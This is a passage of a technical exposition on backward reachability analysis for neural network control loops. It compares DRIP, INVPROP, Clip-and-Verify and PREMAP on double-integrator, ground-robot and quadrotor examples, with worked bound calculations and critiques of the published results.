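An affine function on a simplex takes its minimum at a corner, where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Each corner corresponds to one vertex of the polytope, so CROWN can find the minimum by evaluating the function at every vertex and taking the smallest value. This represents the polytope exactly. When CROWN substitutes backward to find M and q, it stops before the vertex layer, so the resulting inequalities constrain the state rather than the weights.

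For example, suppose a neuron's input is p + v − 4.75. Over the parallelogram from the zero-control example, this input ranges from −0.25 to 0.25. Over the smallest box around the parallelogram, it ranges from −0.75 to 0.75, because the box includes states where position and velocity are both high or both low. This range is three times as wide, so the neuron's triangle has nine times the area.

Everett and colleagues also tested a variant called DRIP-HPoly, which keeps the polytope as its estimate but relaxes the network over a box around it. The "H" stands for half-space, since the variant describes the polytope only by its inequalities, without converting them into vertices. It still uses the target's facets but loses the tighter limits on the neurons that come from relaxing the network over the polytope itself.

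*Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Behl, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) derives a tighter relaxation for networks whose input lies in a simplex. This relaxation could improve DRIP, and Everett and colleagues name it as future work. For a neuron in the first layer, its upper bound interpolates between the neuron's true outputs at the corners, so it is exact at each one. In the earlier example with the square, the bound would be exact for both neurons at all four corners, unlike the chord. However, the bound is a function of the vertex weights, so turning it into a facet in terms of the state would take a further step.

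### How the description grows

Each pass adds one inequality for every facet of the target. Suppose that the state has n dimensions, the target is a box with 2n facets, and DRIP makes k passes per time step. The first domain is also a box, so after one time step the estimate has at most

2n + k · 2n = 2n(1 + k)

facets. This estimate is the target for the next time step, so each pass there adds 2n(1 + k) inequalities instead of 2n. After two time steps the limit is 2n(1 + k + k²), and after t time steps it is

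2n(1 + k + k² + … + kᵗ),

which grows roughly as n·kᵗ. For a two-dimensional system with five passes per step, the successive limits are 24, 124, 624, 3,124 and 15,624.

These are worst-case numbers, and many of the inequalities may be redundant. After four passes in the running example, the list has ten inequalities, but only x ≥ −0.5 and x ≤ 1.006 matter.

Converting the inequalities into vertices can take much longer. For an n-dimensional polytope with F facets and v vertices, the time grows as F²nv. This is manageable in two dimensions, where a polygon has as many vertices as sides, but in n dimensions v can grow as F^⌊n/2⌋. With six dimensions and five passes, the polytope can already have 72 facets at the first time step, and as many as 54,672 vertices. Each vertex also adds a neuron to the extra layer, and CROWN's running time grows with the cube of the layer width.

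DRIP-HPoly avoids this conversion. It solves two linear programs per state dimension in each pass to find a box around the polytope, so for a fixed number of time steps, the computation it needs grows only polynomially with the state dimension. But it still accumulates facets, so the computation remains exponential in the number of time steps.

To limit the growth in facets, Everett and colleagues suggest solving linear programs at each pass or time step to find an outer bound on the latest estimate with a fixed number of facets. The target for the next time step then also has a fixed number of facets. The result is still guaranteed to contain the true set, but the looser enclosure brings back some of the wrapping effect.

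They did not find this necessary for the two systems they tested, but both had only two state dimensions, and the longer analysis covered five time steps. Kotha and colleagues later reported that the DRIP implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps.

### What each change contributes on the double integrator

To separate the effects of these ideas, Everett and colleagues ran an ablation on the double integrator, using the same controller as the earlier backward methods, with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They compared four algorithms, including BReachLP-Iterate, which adds the refinement loop to BReach-LP but keeps its boxes and linear programs:

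| Algorithm | Refines the domain | Estimate | Relaxation domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | No | Box | Box |
| BReachLP-Iterate | Yes | Box | Box |
| DRIP-HPoly | Yes | Polytope | Box |
| DRIP | Yes | Polytope | Polytope |

They measured the error of the last estimate as

(area of the estimate − area of the true set) / (area of the true set).

An error of 0 means the estimate is exact, and an error of 1 means it has twice the true area. Rober's papers instead compared each estimate with the tightest *rectangle* around the true set. In the zero-control example, the smallest box around the five-step set would have an error of 0 on Rober's measure and 5 on this one. The figures from the two sets of experiments are therefore not comparable, and the newer measure reflects an advantage of polytopes that the older one did not.

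Refining the domain with boxes improved the bounds substantially over the first five passes, and further passes made no difference. A box can stop improving while still loose, because it includes corners far from a slanted true set. The relaxation has to cover those corners too, and if the states it allows still touch all four sides of the box, the next pass returns the same box.

With five passes, DRIP-HPoly bounded the first three backprojection sets almost perfectly, but its bounds on the last two were still somewhat loose. DRIP bounded those two much more tightly. With one pass per time step, the two algorithms gave the same result because the first pass always relaxes the network over the box around the backreachable set.

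Overall, DRIP reduced BReach-LP's error by a factor of 371 without any partitioning, in a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds. Switching from boxes to polytopes reduced both the error and the running time, because closed-form inequalities replaced many of the linear programs. Relaxing over polytopes then reduced the error further and added little running time, since finding the vertices takes little computation in two dimensions.

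The factor of 371 is relative to BReach-LP, the loosest of the earlier algorithms. By Rober's measure, ReBReach-LP had already reduced BReach-LP's error on this system about eightfold, so DRIP's advantage over the tightest earlier method would be smaller. The ablation also covers only one small network and one target, and doesn't show how the gain changes with dimension.

### The ground robot and safety for all time

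For the ground robot, Everett and colleagues divided the square obstacle into four equal cells, ran DRIP for one time step on each, and took the convex hull of the four results. BReach-LP had needed 16 cells, and it divided the backreachable set instead of the obstacle.

Dividing only the target worked poorly in the earlier partitioning experiments, but it can help in DRIP because the backreachable set is only the starting point, and later passes can benefit from the smaller target. In the running example, the right half of the target, [0, 0.5], has the backprojection set [0, 1]. The first pass returns [0, 1.46]. The ReLU is linear over this interval, so the second pass gives exactly [0, 1].

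After 15 passes, DRIP's bound for the robot lay entirely inside the obstacle. This proves that a robot that starts outside the obstacle can never enter it, however long it runs. The one-step backprojection set contains every state from which the network drives the robot into the obstacle in one step. The bound contains this set, so every such state is already inside the obstacle.

Rober and colleagues proved this result in the appendix to their follow-up paper, as a special case of a more general lemma. If the bound for a later step, say the third, fits inside the obstacle but the first two do not, then any state four steps away from the obstacle is one step away from a state inside it, so it already belongs to the one-step set. The same reasoning applies to five or more steps. Every state that ever leads to a collision therefore lies in the obstacle or in one of the first two bounds, and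 a robot that starts anywhere else will never collide.

For the robot, this result is much stronger than the earlier certificates, which covered nine time steps from one starting box. It holds for every starting position outside the obstacle. The analysis only had to look one step back, which also avoids the exponential growth in facets over time. Everett and colleagues simulated the robot from 400 random starting positions as an illustration, but the proof does not depend on those runs.

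Such a certificate is possible only if the true one-step set already lies inside the obstacle. In the running example it doesn't, because the controller moves the state 0.8 to 0.4, which is in the target, so no refinement could produce a certificate. The certificate also covers the robot's position only at the time steps. In this model, a robot could start at (−1.1, 0.5) and be at (−0.5, 1.1) one second later. Both positions are outside the square, but the straight line between them cuts across its corner. To rule out such a collision, one could enlarge the obstacle enough to cover the motion between steps and rerun the analysis.

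## INVPROP: using the output constraint to tighten every layer

DRIP uses the target only to shrink the domain, then computes the limits on every hidden neuron from the states that remain. INVPROP (Inverse Propagation), which Kotha and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the target to tighten the limits on each neuron directly. Tighter limits make the ReLU triangles smaller, even when the domain cannot shrink.

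The method applies to any ReLU network f whose input x lies in a known box X and whose output must satisfy linear constraints. The inputs that produce such an output form the *preimage* of the constraints. For a feedback loop, f combines the controller network and the plant, so its output is the next state. The constraints describe the target, and the preimage is the backprojection set.

### Constraints before and after a neuron

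Kotha and colleagues explain the idea with a network of two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1),  with x in [−2, 2] and y in [1, 1.02]

Suppose we want limits on the input to the first ReLU, which is x itself. The constraints before this neuron give [−2, 2]. The constraints after it give x ≤ 1.02, because the second ReLU's output cannot be negative, so the first can output at most 1.02. They give no lower limit, since the first ReLU outputs zero for every negative x. Intersecting the two results gives [−2, 1.02].

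Using all the constraints together gives the interval [0, 0.01], which is about 300 times narrower than the intersection. If x were negative, the first ReLU would output 0 and the second would output less than 1, so y could not reach 1. Therefore x ≥ 0, both neurons are active, and y = 2x + 1. Since y is at most 1.02, x is at most 0.01.

In this network the neuron's input is also the network's input, so DRIP's loop would find the same limits by shrinking the domain. The limits can differ one layer deeper, as in the network y = ReLU(0.5 − |x|) with x in [−1, 1], where the first layer computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the target is y ≤ 0.1, the states that satisfy it have |x| ≥ 0.4 and form two separate intervals at the ends of the domain. The only single interval that contains both is [−1, 1], so domain refinement cannot shrink it. Over that domain, the value entering the last ReLU ranges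 from −0.5 to 0.5. But the output constraint implies that this value is at most 0.1, which reduces the area of the neuron's triangle from 0.125 to 0.025.

The smaller triangle does not improve the estimate in this example, where [−1, 1] is already the best interval. In a controller, though, the same neuron usually affects several components of the next state, so a limit on the next position can tighten the bounds on a neuron that also affects the next velocity.

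### One minimisation per direction

INVPROP describes the preimage by half-spaces, each of which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Given a direction c, it looks for the smallest value of c·x in the preimage:

minimise c·x  subject to  x ∈ X and H f(x) + d ≤ 0

If the minimum of c·x over the preimage is μ, the whole preimage lies in the half-space c·x ≥ μ. Choosing c = (1, 0) gives the smallest first coordinate, and c = (−1, 0) gives the largest, with its sign reversed. Intersecting the half-spaces for all directions would give the preimage's convex hull, and a finite number of directions gives a polytope around it. Any number below μ also gives a valid but looser half-space, so a good lower bound on μ is enough.

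One way to solve the problem exactly is to give each ReLU a binary variable that records whether the neuron is active. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, but solving it is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Replacing each ReLU with its triangle removes the binary variables and leaves a linear program, whose minimum is at or below the true one. The same program can bound a hidden neuron if we minimise or maximise that neuron's input instead of c·x. Because the program includes the output constraint, these bounds can be tighter than those from the domain alone. But this requires solving two linear programs per neuron, and each tighter bound makes it worthwhile to solve them all again. Kotha and colleagues judged this to be too much computation and used the program's Lagrangian dual instead, which gives lower bounds without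 a solver.

### The dual bound

The dual replaces the output constraint H f(x) + d ≤ 0 with a term γ·(H f(x) + d) added to the quantity being minimised, where γ holds one non-negative Lagrange multiplier for each row of the constraint. The remaining calculation resembles CROWN's backward substitution.

To write it down, fold H and d into the network's last layer. Layer i then computes yᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, with z₀ = x and zᵢ = ReLU(yᵢ), and the constraint on the last of the m layers is simply yₘ ≤ 0. Let wᵢ be the coefficients of yᵢ in the expression as it moves backward. They start at wₘ = γ. Passing through the weights gives ŵᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀwᵢ₊₁, the coefficients of the ReLU outputs zᵢ. Passing through a ReLU with limits l and u then changes its coefficient as follows:

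| Neuron | New coefficient w |
|---|---|
| Always active (l ≥ 0) | ŵ |
| Always inactive (u ≤ 0) | 0 |
| l < 0 < u, and ŵ ≥ 0 | αŵ, from the lower line z ≥ αy |
| l < 0 < u, and ŵ < 0 | ŵ · u/(u − l), from the chord |

Each α is a slope between 0 and 1, which the algorithm can choose. When the calculation reaches the input, the coefficients there are r = c + W₁ᵀw₁, and the bound is

g(α, γ) = Σₖ min(rₖlₖ, rₖuₖ) + Σᵢ bᵢ·wᵢ + Σ hŵ

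In the first sum, lₖ and uₖ are the ends of the input box in coordinate k, and the minimum picks whichever end gives the lower value. The second sum collects the constants from the biases. The last sum runs over the neurons that use the chord. There, h = −ul/(u − l) is the height of the chord at zero, where the true ReLU outputs 0. Since ŵ is negative for these neurons, each one lowers the bound. Narrower limits reduce h, and a neuron whose limits no longer straddle zero drops out of the sum. (Kotha and colleagues write the coefficients with the opposite sign.)

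The bound holds for every α in [0, 1] and every γ ≥ 0. For any x in the preimage, yₘ ≤ 0, so adding γ·yₘ to c·x cannot increase it. Replacing a ReLU with a line on the correct side cannot increase the value either, nor can taking the minimum over the box. The result is therefore at most c·x. It equals the minimum of the linear program when α and γ are optimal. Other values give a looser but still valid bound, so the search for good values can stop at any time.

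The two-neuron network shows the effect of the price. To find the smallest x, use the constraint y ≥ 1. Over [−2, 2], the chords of the two neurons add up to 1.25x + 2.5, and the formula becomes g = −2|1 − 1.25γ| − 1.5γ:

| Price γ | Lower bound on x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.4 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −2 |

All four bounds are valid because the smallest x in the preimage is 0. At γ = 0, the output constraint has no effect and the bound is the end of the box. At γ = 0.8, the bound is the tightest that the chords allow, and increasing γ further loosens it.

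The slopes affect the upper bound on x. With both slopes at 0.5, the best multiplier on the output constraint gives an upper bound of 0.52. With both at 1, the bound is 0.01, which is exact.

INVPROP computes a lower bound on a hidden neuron by setting c to zero and adding 1 to that neuron's coefficient when the calculation reaches its layer. Adding −1 instead gives the negative of the upper bound. If γ = 0, the coefficients in all later layers are zero, so the calculation effectively starts at the neuron and uses only what comes before it. This special case of INVPROP is ordinary bound propagation with adjustable slopes.

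In the |x| example, a multiplier of 1 and a slope of 1 give the output constraint a coefficient of +1 on the last neuron's input. This cancels the −1 from the upper bound and leaves the constant −0.1, so the input is at most 0.1. The terms cancel before the calculation reaches the first layer, so relaxing that layer adds no error.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) generalises the bound from triangle relaxations to other linear relaxations, and from constraints on the last layer to constraints that combine neurons from several layers.

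### The algorithm

INVPROP improves these bounds in repeated sweeps:

1. **Initialise the limits.** Compute limits on every neuron from the input box, using cheap forward propagation. Kotha and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and then tighten the result with a symbolic method. They set every α to 0.5 and every γ to 0.025.
2. **Sweep backward.** Go from the last hidden layer to the input. In each layer, improve the lower and upper limits of all neurons by gradient ascent, which adjusts α and γ in small steps that raise g. Always use the latest limits for the other layers.
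3. **Bound the chosen directions.** Use gradient ascent in the same way to raise the lower bound on c·x for each direction c.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the bounds on c·x stop improving.

Each bound on a neuron has its own α and γ, because the values that work best for one neuron are rarely the best for another. The calculation consists of forward and backward passes through the network, so standard deep-learning software can compute the gradients and process a whole layer in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

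The limits on the hidden neurons do not depend on c, so the same limits work for every direction. In two dimensions, Kotha and colleagues used 40 directions, spaced nine degrees apart. In n dimensions, a box needs only 2n directions, but a close fit around a rounded set would need far more. DRIP takes its directions from the target's facets, so there is no need to choose them.

The tightened limits hold only for inputs that satisfy the output constraint. Other inputs may well exceed them, so one cannot reuse the limits for another target. Reusing them within the same problem is sound for the same reason as in DRIP, provided the starting box X contains every state of interest.

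### Why one sweep is not enough

In ordinary bound propagation, the bounds on a layer depend only on the layers before it, so a single pass from the first layer to the last computes them all. In INVPROP, the output constraint also affects the bounds on an early layer, through the triangle relaxations of all the later layers. Tightening the bounds on the fifth layer can therefore improve those on the second, which can in turn improve those on the fifth.

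The same feedback appears between the two neurons in the first example. Suppose each sweep finds the best bounds that the current triangles allow:

| Sweep | Limits on x before the sweep | Limits on x after the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−1.2, 0.01] |
| 2 | [−1.2, 0.01] | [−0.0137, 0.01] |
| 3 | [−0.0137, 0.01] | [−0.0041, 0.01] |
| 4 | [−0.0041, 0.01] | [−0.0017, 0.01] |

After the second sweep, the second neuron's input, x + 1, is always positive, so its triangle disappears and only the first neuron still contributes an error. Each further sweep more than halves the distance to the true lower end.

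The effect can be much greater in larger networks. For the set of states ten steps from the obstacle in the double integrator, repeated sweeps narrowed the intervals in the second hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude, and the volume of the final estimate fell by about four orders of magnitude.

### Cost and depth

The computation in each sweep grows with the square of the network's depth, because each of the m layers of neurons must be bounded with a pass through all m layers, from output to input. CROWN's computation is also quadratic when it computes the limits on every layer, but it usually does so only once. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifiers then keep those limits fixed and optimise only the final layer, because hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. INVPROP instead recomputes the hidden limits in every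 sweep.

This matters for backprojection over many steps, because symbolic analysis chains copies of the loop into one deeper network. Applying the output constraint only to the layers nearest the output limits the computation. Kotha and colleagues did this for an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, tightening only the last two intermediate layers.

In that experiment, they used INVPROP to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to an image leads to a wrong answer. The output constraint describes the wrong answers, so if the constraints contradict each other, no image in the box produces one. They added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier built on CROWN. Of 116 difficult cases, the original version proved 48 within five minutes each, and the extended version proved six more.

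### What branching repairs

The triangles remain inexact after many sweeps, and the estimate is convex even if the preimage is not. Partitioning the input box, which Kotha and colleagues call input branching, reduces both errors.

They measured the effect on a small classifier trained on two separate clusters of points, with an extra output for inputs unlike either cluster. The preimage in question contained the inputs that the network treated as familiar. A ratio of 1 means that the estimate has the same area as the true set:

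| Method | Area ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP with four cells | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

The mixed-integer program has no relaxation error, so nearly all of its excess area comes from enclosing a non-convex set in a convex one. INVPROP's estimate includes this excess too, and its relaxation adds the rest. With four cells, INVPROP produced a tighter estimate than the mixed-integer program did without branching, in less than a hundredth of the time. But the number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension, as it does for the grids in earlier backward methods.

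### Output constraints before INVPROP

Before 2023, other methods had already used the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. Kotha and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues, whose 2021 tool DeepSRGR did this for robustness verification, and two later groups that tightened intermediate bounds in a similar way. All of these methods relied on linear-program solvers. INVPROP's contribution was to do the tightening within bound propagation.

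On four networks that classify handwritten digits, with 50 images each, DeepSRGR proved 133 of the 200 cases, with average times per case from 13 minutes on the smallest network to two and a half hours on the largest. α,β-CROWN with INVPROP proved 154, with averages below nine seconds. Most of the improvement comes from the verifier rather than INVPROP, since α,β-CROWN proved 149 without output constraints. DeepSRGR's figures come from its own paper, so the hardware was different.

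### Splitting more and tightening less

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which computes both inner and outer bounds on preimages, leaves the hidden limits looser and uses the time to split the problem more often. It computes affine bounds on the output, turns each output constraint into a half-space of inputs, and splits the region where its estimate seems loosest. As in guided partitioning, random samples affect only where it splits. The computation needed to use the output constraint grows only linearly with depth.

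On a small two-dimensional parking task, INVPROP gave slightly tighter outer bounds in less time: an average ratio of 1.06 in 0.84 seconds, against 1.08 in 1.15 seconds for PREMAP. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to INVPROP's tighter hidden limits, which reduce the number of splits it needs. On three larger controllers from reinforcement learning, PREMAP was much faster:

| Controller | INVPROP: ratio and time | PREMAP: ratio and time |
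|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.12 in 225 s | 1.24 in 5.8 s |
| Lunarlander | 1.38 in 358 s | 1.25 in 50 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1.88 in 361 s | 1.23 in 8.8 s |

PREMAP stopped once its ratio fell below 1.25, so the Cartpole result does not show which method would reach 1.12 sooner. On the other two controllers, PREMAP was tighter and faster. These networks have only two hidden layers, so the quadratic growth of INVPROP's computation with depth cannot be the main reason. But they have up to 256 neurons per layer, each with limits to optimise in every cell. PREMAP also chooses its splits more carefully.

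Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, tested a form of backward tightening that needs less computation in PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP. When PREMAP2 splits on a neuron, one branch assumes that the neuron's input is negative and the other that it is not. PREMAP2 uses a closed formula to turn each assumption into limits on the earlier layers, then updates the limits on the later layers. In an ablation on image classifiers, this tightening had only a minor effect, because the extra computation offset part of the gain. Choosing better neurons to split helped more. On the two-cluster classifier, PREMAP2 reached a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds without a GPU, compared with INVPROP's 1.14 in 12 seconds.

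Another way to reduce computation is to give up certainty. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use decision trees and sampling to find boxes that probably cover a chosen fraction of the preimage. This may help with debugging but does not give the outer bound needed for an obstacle.

### Clipping with constraints already at hand

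Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, tightens the bounds on hidden neurons without a new backward pass for each one. An ordinary CROWN pass bounds every neuron and the output by affine functions of the input. The output bounds turn the output constraint into a half-space of inputs, g·x + h ≤ 0, which Clip-and-Verify uses in two ways to tighten the neuron bounds.

*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box around the part that satisfies the constraint. It then evaluates the stored functions over the smaller box, which tightens the limits on all the hidden neurons at once. In the two-neuron network, the stored chords turn y ≥ 1 into 1.25x + 2.5 ≥ 1, so one division raises the lower end of the input box from −2 to −1.2. For a network with three hidden layers, updating the limits this way took 0.3 seconds, while a full new pass could take 10 seconds.

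*Complete clipping* keeps the half-space and minimises a neuron's stored function over the part of the box that lies inside it. With one constraint, the dual has a single multiplier, as in INVPROP with one output constraint. But the stored functions are fixed, so there are no slopes to optimise, and sorting at most n candidate values of the multiplier, where n is the input dimension, gives the exact optimum.

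The shortcut loses the cancellation that makes INVPROP effective in deeper layers. In the example with |x|, the half-space must contain both ends of [−1, 1], so it cannot remove anything between them. Neither form of clipping can therefore match INVPROP, which lowers the limit on the last neuron from 0.5 to 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on proofs that neural network controllers are stable. These proofs require a yes-or-no answer instead of a backprojection set. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping completed the proof in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. For a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. On the nn4sys benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced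 the time to 1,194 seconds.

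## Applying INVPROP to obstacle avoidance

INVPROP works on a single ReLU network with linear constraints on its output, and a feedback loop does not quite have that form. The next state, x⁺ = A x + B π(x) + c, depends on the current state x both through the controller π and directly through A x. The controller term is easy to include, since multiplying the controller's output by B only changes the last linear layer. But the direct term requires x to pass through the hidden layers unchanged, and an ordinary feedforward network has no connections that skip its ReLUs.

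### Carrying the state past the ReLUs

A ReLU leaves non-negative numbers alone. Kotha and colleagues therefore shift the state so that it cannot be negative, send it through extra neurons alongside the controller, and shift it back at the end. Suppose that every state of interest satisfies x ≥ M in each coordinate. A controller with two hidden layers then becomes

- first hidden layer: h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and s₁ = ReLU(x − M)
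- second hidden layer: h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂) and s₂ = ReLU(s₁)
- output: x⁺ = A(s₂ + M) + B(W₃h₂ + b₃) + c

The neurons in h₁ and h₂ come from the controller, and those in s₁ and s₂ hold the shifted state. The state neurons are always active, so they need no triangle relaxation and add no error. M must be a true lower bound on the state, because the ReLU would clip any value below it and the network would then describe a different plant.

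Writing x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) would avoid choosing M, but both neurons switch at zero and need relaxing. In the running example, with x between −2.5 and 2.5, the right end of the one-step bound is 1.5 with the shifted encoding, the same as with BReach-LP, and 1.75 with the unshifted encoding. Kotha and colleagues also found it better to avoid the extra relaxations.

Their first test is the double integrator, with position p, velocity v and one control u:

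A = [1 1; 0 1],  B = [0.5; 1]

so that p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u and v⁺ = v + u. The combined network has layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. Two neurons in each hidden layer carry the state, which leaves ten and five for the controller. The controller in the earlier backward papers had five and five, so the two sets of experiments do not use quite the same loop.

The obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. As constraints on the network's output, it is

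p⁺ − 5 ≤ 0,  4.5 − p⁺ ≤ 0,  v⁺ − 0.25 ≤ 0,  −v⁺ − 0.25 ≤ 0

The four rows of H f(x) + d ≤ 0 describe the obstacle, and each has its own multiplier in INVPROP's dual bound. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) lists two common ways to check whether a control loop avoids an obstacle: compute the reachable sets and check whether they overlap the obstacle, or add the property as extra layers after the dynamics and test whether the result is feasible. INVPROP combines elements of both, since it encodes the obstacle in the last layer but returns a set.

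Control limits fit into the same form. To keep a command u between a and b, compute

y = ReLU(u − a),  z = ReLU(b − a − y),  clipped command = b − z

The result is a when u is below a, because y = 0, and b when u is above b, because z = 0. So clipping takes two more layers, each with one neuron per control. This fits the layer sizes Kotha and colleagues give for their quadrotor: 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3. The first two layers each hold 20 controller neurons and six state coordinates, and the next two each hold three controls and the same six coordinates. The three outputs are presumably the coordinates of the next position. The clipping neurons may need relaxing, unlike the state neurons, but they keep the commands within their limits, which has to be assumed with DRIP.

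### Ten steps as one network

Kotha and colleagues look several steps back by feeding the output of one copy of the network into the next. They merge the last linear layer of each copy with the first linear layer of the next, so t copies of the three-layer network have 2t + 1 layers. Ten steps give 21 layers with 190 hidden neurons.

The obstacle constraint stays at the end of this long network. Unlike BReach-LP, INVPROP bounds the ten-step set directly against the obstacle, with no intermediate boxes for the wrapping effect to enlarge. Errors from each copy's ReLU triangles still add up along the path, so Kotha and colleagues' statement that inaccuracies do not accumulate is true of the boxes but not of the whole bound.

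Many of the neuron limits are already available from the previous step, because each new copy goes at the front of the network and the layers after it still lead to the same obstacle. Kotha and colleagues reuse these limits for every layer that the merging leaves unchanged. In the ten-step network, this leaves the limits of three hidden layers to tighten, which contain 31 of the 190 neurons.

Reuse saves considerable computation because a sweep makes one pass through the network for each of the 2t hidden layers and so processes 2t(2t + 1) layers. If we compute all the sets from one step to ten with one sweep each, we process 1,650 layers without reuse and 357 with it. In general, reuse makes the total grow with the square of the number of steps instead of the cube. The passes still get longer with every step, so long horizons still require a lot of computation.

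In the running example, suppose the one-step problem has already converged to the limits [−0.5, 1], which become the limits in the second copy. With a starting box of [−4, 4], successive sweeps give upper bounds of 2.67, 2.09 and 2.01 for the two-step set. The true value is 2, and ReBReach-LP stopped at 2.31.

Reusing the old limits adds a condition to the guarantee, because they hold only for states in the box assumed in the earlier computation. If the system can leave that box and later reach the obstacle, the limits may be wrong for that path, so the starting box has to contain every state the system can pass through on the way. Rober and colleagues make a similar assumption, that their operating region contains all possible previous states. They point out that someone who knows the system has to supply this region, because the obstacle alone does not rule out unrealistically high starting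 speeds.

### The double integrator

Kotha and colleagues computed the sets from one to ten steps before the obstacle, using 40 directions for each polytope. They compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP, which tightens its boxes in a second backward pass. The ratio below is the area of the estimate divided by the area of the true set:

| Method | Partitioned | Area ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | Yes | 4,021 | 42.9 s |
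| INVPROP | No | 1.46 | 17.9 s |

INVPROP's estimate is about 2,750 times smaller, which Kotha and colleagues report as "over 2500×". The running times differ by a factor of 2.4, not the 2.5 given in the text. This test ran on server CPUs, so the speed is not due to a GPU.

A ratio of 4,021 is much higher than the error of 2.97 that Rober and colleagues reported for ReBReach-LP on a similar system. But they looked back only five steps and compared the estimate with the tightest rectangle around the true set. Kotha and colleagues looked back ten steps and compared it with the set itself, which puts a method that returns boxes at a disadvantage. With the control fixed at zero, for example, even the best box around the ten-step set has 11 times the set's area.

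So part of the gap comes from comparing a 40-sided polytope with a rectangle. Running INVPROP with only the four directions of a box would show how large that part is, but Kotha and colleagues do not report doing this. I would guess it is the smaller part, since a factor of 11 is far below 4,021, but the true sets under the trained controller may be thinner than those in the zero-control example.

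The repeated sweeps matter more. Since they shrank INVPROP's ten-step estimate about ten-thousandfold, it must have started out at least as loose as ReBReach-LP's.

The figure of 1.46 is approximate because Kotha and colleagues estimated both areas from a million random samples. If the true set filled a thousandth of the sampled region, about 1,000 samples would land in it, and the typical error in its estimated area would be 3%. A smaller set would make the ratio less reliable. The sampling does not affect the guarantee, only our estimate of how tight the bound is.

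An exact reference is possible in principle. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) exactly represents the backprojection set of a linear plant with a ReLU controller. The representation needs one binary variable per ReLU, so its size grows only linearly with the number of neurons. But with 15 controller neurons per step, the ten-step set would need 150 binary variables and could be a union of up to 2¹⁵⁰ pieces, so computing its area could be far harder than constructing the representation.

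### The quadrotor

The second test uses the six-dimensional quadrotor from Rober and colleagues' ablation. The obstacle is a cube two units wide in position, with each velocity between −1 and 1, and the quadrotor starts in a small box about five units away.

Kotha and colleagues looked one step back and bounded only the three position coordinates, which takes six directions. They ran ReBReach-LP with and without partitioning, and INVPROP without it. The average side is the cube root of the volume:

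| Method | Cells | Volume of position box | Average side | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | 1 | 64 | 4 | 11.8 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 0.4 | 662.2 s |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 0.029 | 213.8 s |

These numbers do not match the paper's text, which gives INVPROP's box as 257 times smaller than the best earlier one, while 0.064 divided by 0.0000249 is about 2,570. The text also gives a speed-up of 3.29, while the times in the table give 3.10. The version that Kotha and colleagues published at NeurIPS has the same table and text. The factor of ten suggests a misplaced decimal point, either in one of the volumes or in the text, but the paper does not show which. Either way, INVPROP is much tighter than ReBReach-LP with the full grid, and about three times faster.

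The benefit of the extra tightness is less clear. Rober and colleagues had already certified this scenario as safe, so a smaller box does not change the conclusion. Their guided partitioning took 28 seconds on a desktop processor. Kotha and colleagues did not run it as a baseline. The machines and the computed sets differ, but someone who only wants to know whether the quadrotor is safe would probably get an answer sooner from guided partitioning.

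The position box also proves less than Rober and colleagues' certificate. Their one-step estimate lay inside the obstacle set in all six dimensions, so the certificate covered later steps too. A box in position alone cannot establish this, because a state with its position inside the cube can have a velocity of 2, which puts it outside the obstacle set. INVPROP's result shows that the quadrotor does not start one step away from the obstacle, but ruling out later collisions by the same argument would also require bounds on the velocities. This would take six more directions, and the hidden limits could stay the same.

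The table also doesn't show how close INVPROP came to the true set, since it doesn't give the true set's volume. Sampling would hardly help estimate that volume, because only about three of a million points spread evenly over the cube would land in INVPROP's box.

### The missing comparison with DRIP

ReBReach-LP was no longer the tightest method available, since DRIP had appeared the year before. Kotha and colleagues left DRIP out because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps. They say in a footnote that INVPROP also gave better bounds than DRIP in preliminary experiments, but they report no figures.

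The instability explains why DRIP is missing from the ten-step table, but it would not have prevented a comparison over five steps, which is as far back as Everett and colleagues went. For the quadrotor, one step was enough, and DRIP-HPoly could have avoided the slow conversion to vertices.

We cannot settle this by comparing the published numbers. DRIP's factor of 371 is relative to BReach-LP, while INVPROP's factor of 2,750 is relative to ReBReach-LP, with a different controller and twice as many steps. By DRIP's error measure, the area ratio minus one, INVPROP's ten-step error is 0.46, but we would need DRIP's error on the same ten-step problem to compare the methods.

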